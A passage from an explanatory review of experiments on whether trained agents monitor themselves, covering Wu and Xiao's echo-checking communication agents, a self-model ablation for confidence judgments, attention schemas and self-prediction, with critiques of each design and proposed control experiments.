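They also suggest changing the activations that encode the position and checking whether the agent changes its route, but they have not yet done this. This test matters because some probes in the Sokoban experiments predicted well but had little effect when researchers used them to steer the agent.

The teleport traps could help test whether the agent monitors the reliability of its position estimate. A trap moves the agent without changing the room. An agent with a narrow view that lands in the middle of a dark room cannot tell where it is, so its position estimate should be poor until it finds a wall. An evaluator could compare the probe's accuracy before and after each jump, and check whether the agent heads for a wall or otherwise explores more when the estimate is poor. To rule out a learned reaction to the jump itself, the evaluator should also degrade the estimate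 without a jump, by adding noise to the agent's memory. If the agent still explores more, it is responding to how reliable its estimate is, which would be evidence of self-monitoring.

### Agents that check their own messages

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, studied agents that keep track of their own signals. Two agents play a ten-step game. Each has a private state, one of three values, which it sees only at the start. At every step, each agent has to choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's, so they have to tell each other their states. They can send one of six tokens or stay silent, and sending a token carries a small penalty. The tokens have no preset meaning, so each pair develops its own code. With messages, the agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91% of the time, compared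 with 33%, which is chance, without messages.

The channel had a 25% chance of replacing an agent's chosen token with a random one. One step later, the agent received an echo of its own message, so it could detect the replacement. After training, when Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch between the chosen message and the echo, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step.

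An agent might speak up after any odd input, so Wu and Xiao trained further agents with different feedback:

- No echo: the feedback line always indicated silence.
- Yoked: the line carried a token that the same agent had sent at the same step of a different game. The tokens were just as varied and as often garbled, but they had nothing to do with the current message.
- Randomised broadcast: both agents' tokens came back in random order without labels, so the agent had to work out which one was its own.

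They then changed either the agent's own token in its feedback or its partner's token, and measured the change in how often the agent spoke next.

| Feedback during training | Pairs of agents | Own token changed | Partner's token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 10 | +23.1 points | −0.1 points |
| No echo | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Yoked | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Randomised broadcast | 5 | +23.5 | +7.0 |

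All four groups learned to communicate about equally well, so the differences are not due to some agents failing at the game. Wu and Xiao set the rule for judging the yoked agents before they had the results. The yoked agents learned to ignore a useless line, so a line of changing tokens is not enough to produce the reaction. The agents with randomised broadcast reacted without a labelled input, so the reaction does not need one. These agents also reacted somewhat to their partner's token, so they did not perfectly distinguish it from their own.

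The agent also reacted more when reacting was more useful. When Wu and Xiao forced the mismatch at the first, second or third step after the start, the agent became 36, 16 or 3 points more likely to speak. Its next message also improved the partner's accuracy less at later steps, by 25, 8 and then 1 point, because by the third step the partner usually knew the agent's state already. Behavior varied widely across the ten pairs. With ordinary garbling, three regularly sent corrections, five did so occasionally and two hardly ever did.

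Wu and Xiao conclude that the agent compares the echo with the message it meant to send. Part of their evidence is that a probe could read the chosen token from the agent's activations with 100% accuracy, but the token actually sent with only 75%. The 100% is unsurprising because the network computes its message from those same activations. The 75% is about what the probe would score by always naming the chosen token when a quarter of messages are garbled.

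There is also a first-order explanation of the kind Carruthers favours. The echo shows the agent what its partner has just been told. An agent that speaks whenever its partner has wrong or outdated information would react to a garbled echo without comparing it with any intended message. In a further experiment, an agent's private state sometimes changed during the game. The agent was then 52 percentage points more likely to speak even when the echo was correct, and after a garbled echo it sent the token for its new state instead of repeating the old one. This is evidence against a fixed reflex, as Wu and Xiao say, but it also fits an agent that keeps its partner informed.

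An evaluator could separate the two explanations by waiting until the agent chooses silence, then sending the partner a token that correctly describes the agent's state and echoing it back to the agent. The token differs from the silence the agent chose but gives the partner no false information. The agent has no reason to speak, so the evaluator would have to look in its activations for the signal that normally follows a mismatch. If the signal appears, the agent is checking its own output.

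Wu and Xiao also discuss the objection that a thermostat, too, compares a reading with a target. They reply that a person sets a thermostat's target, whereas the agent learned its own. But a thermostat that had learned its target from rewards would still only be controlling a temperature. The reply is right that some of the behaviour was unplanned. The researchers supplied the echo and the reward made corrections worthwhile, but the agents learned to recognise their own token and to decide when to send a correction. They learned to detect only damage to an outgoing message. If an agent chose the wrong token and saw it come back unchanged, it would have no mismatch to detect.

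### Removing a built-in self-model

Researchers who build a self-model into an agent can remove it and see what stops working. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* did this with 20 trained agents that had to classify a faint cue and then bet on their answer. Each agent had a shared memory, called a workspace, and a self-model that summarised the workspace, the agent's other activations and its planned action. The agents learned confidence from a training signal that indicated whether their answers were right.

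| | Self-model present | Self-model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The paper likens this to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. But the agents' design guarantees most of the result. The confidence output received information only from the self-model, while the answer output bypassed it. Without the self-model, the confidence output had no varying input, so it gave nearly the same value, about 0.54, on every trial.

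A more open test would let the confidence output read both the workspace and the self-model during training. Removing the self-model afterward would then test whether the confidence output had come to depend on it. Webb and colleagues trained classifiers that gave informative confidence from the same layer as their answers, so a separate self-model is not always necessary. In one of the 20 agents, a simple probe on the workspace predicted correctness better than the self-model did.

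Removing the self-model was more informative in another experiment from the same paper, where the design did not guarantee the result. The researchers added noise to the agents' workspace. Agents with only a workspace fell to 75% accuracy once the noise reached about 4% of the size of the normal activations. Agents that also had a self-model stayed above 75% even at 50% noise, but they were just as robust when the researchers switched the self-model off and let them act directly on the workspace. Their robustness therefore came from something else in how they were built or trained, and comparing the two groups alone would not have shown this.

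Other researchers have given agents a model of their own attention. In a neural network, attention is a mechanism that gives some inputs more weight than others. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues describe an attention schema as a simplified model of attention that a system uses to predict and control that attention, much as a body schema is a simplified model of the body. They review experiments in which small agents received a direct signal of their own and other agents' attention, and report that these agents cooperated better.

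Better cooperation shows that the extra signal was useful, but a signal about the other agents' attention could be enough to produce it. An evaluator could use Wu and Xiao's yoked control here too, training one group of agents with a signal of their own current attention and another with a signal of their own attention from a different game. If both groups cooperate equally well, the agents are not using information about their current attention.

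A network can also learn to model itself without receiving such a signal. Wu and Xiao describe a study by Premakumar and colleagues, who trained networks to predict their own internal states in addition to their main task. The networks became simpler and more predictable. A high self-prediction score is therefore ambiguous, because a network can improve its score by becoming easier to predict as well as by modelling itself better. The evaluator should train a second network to predict the first one's states, before and after the first has learned to predict itself. If the second network's predictions improve as much as the first's own, the gain comes from simpler activity and is no evidence of a better self-model.
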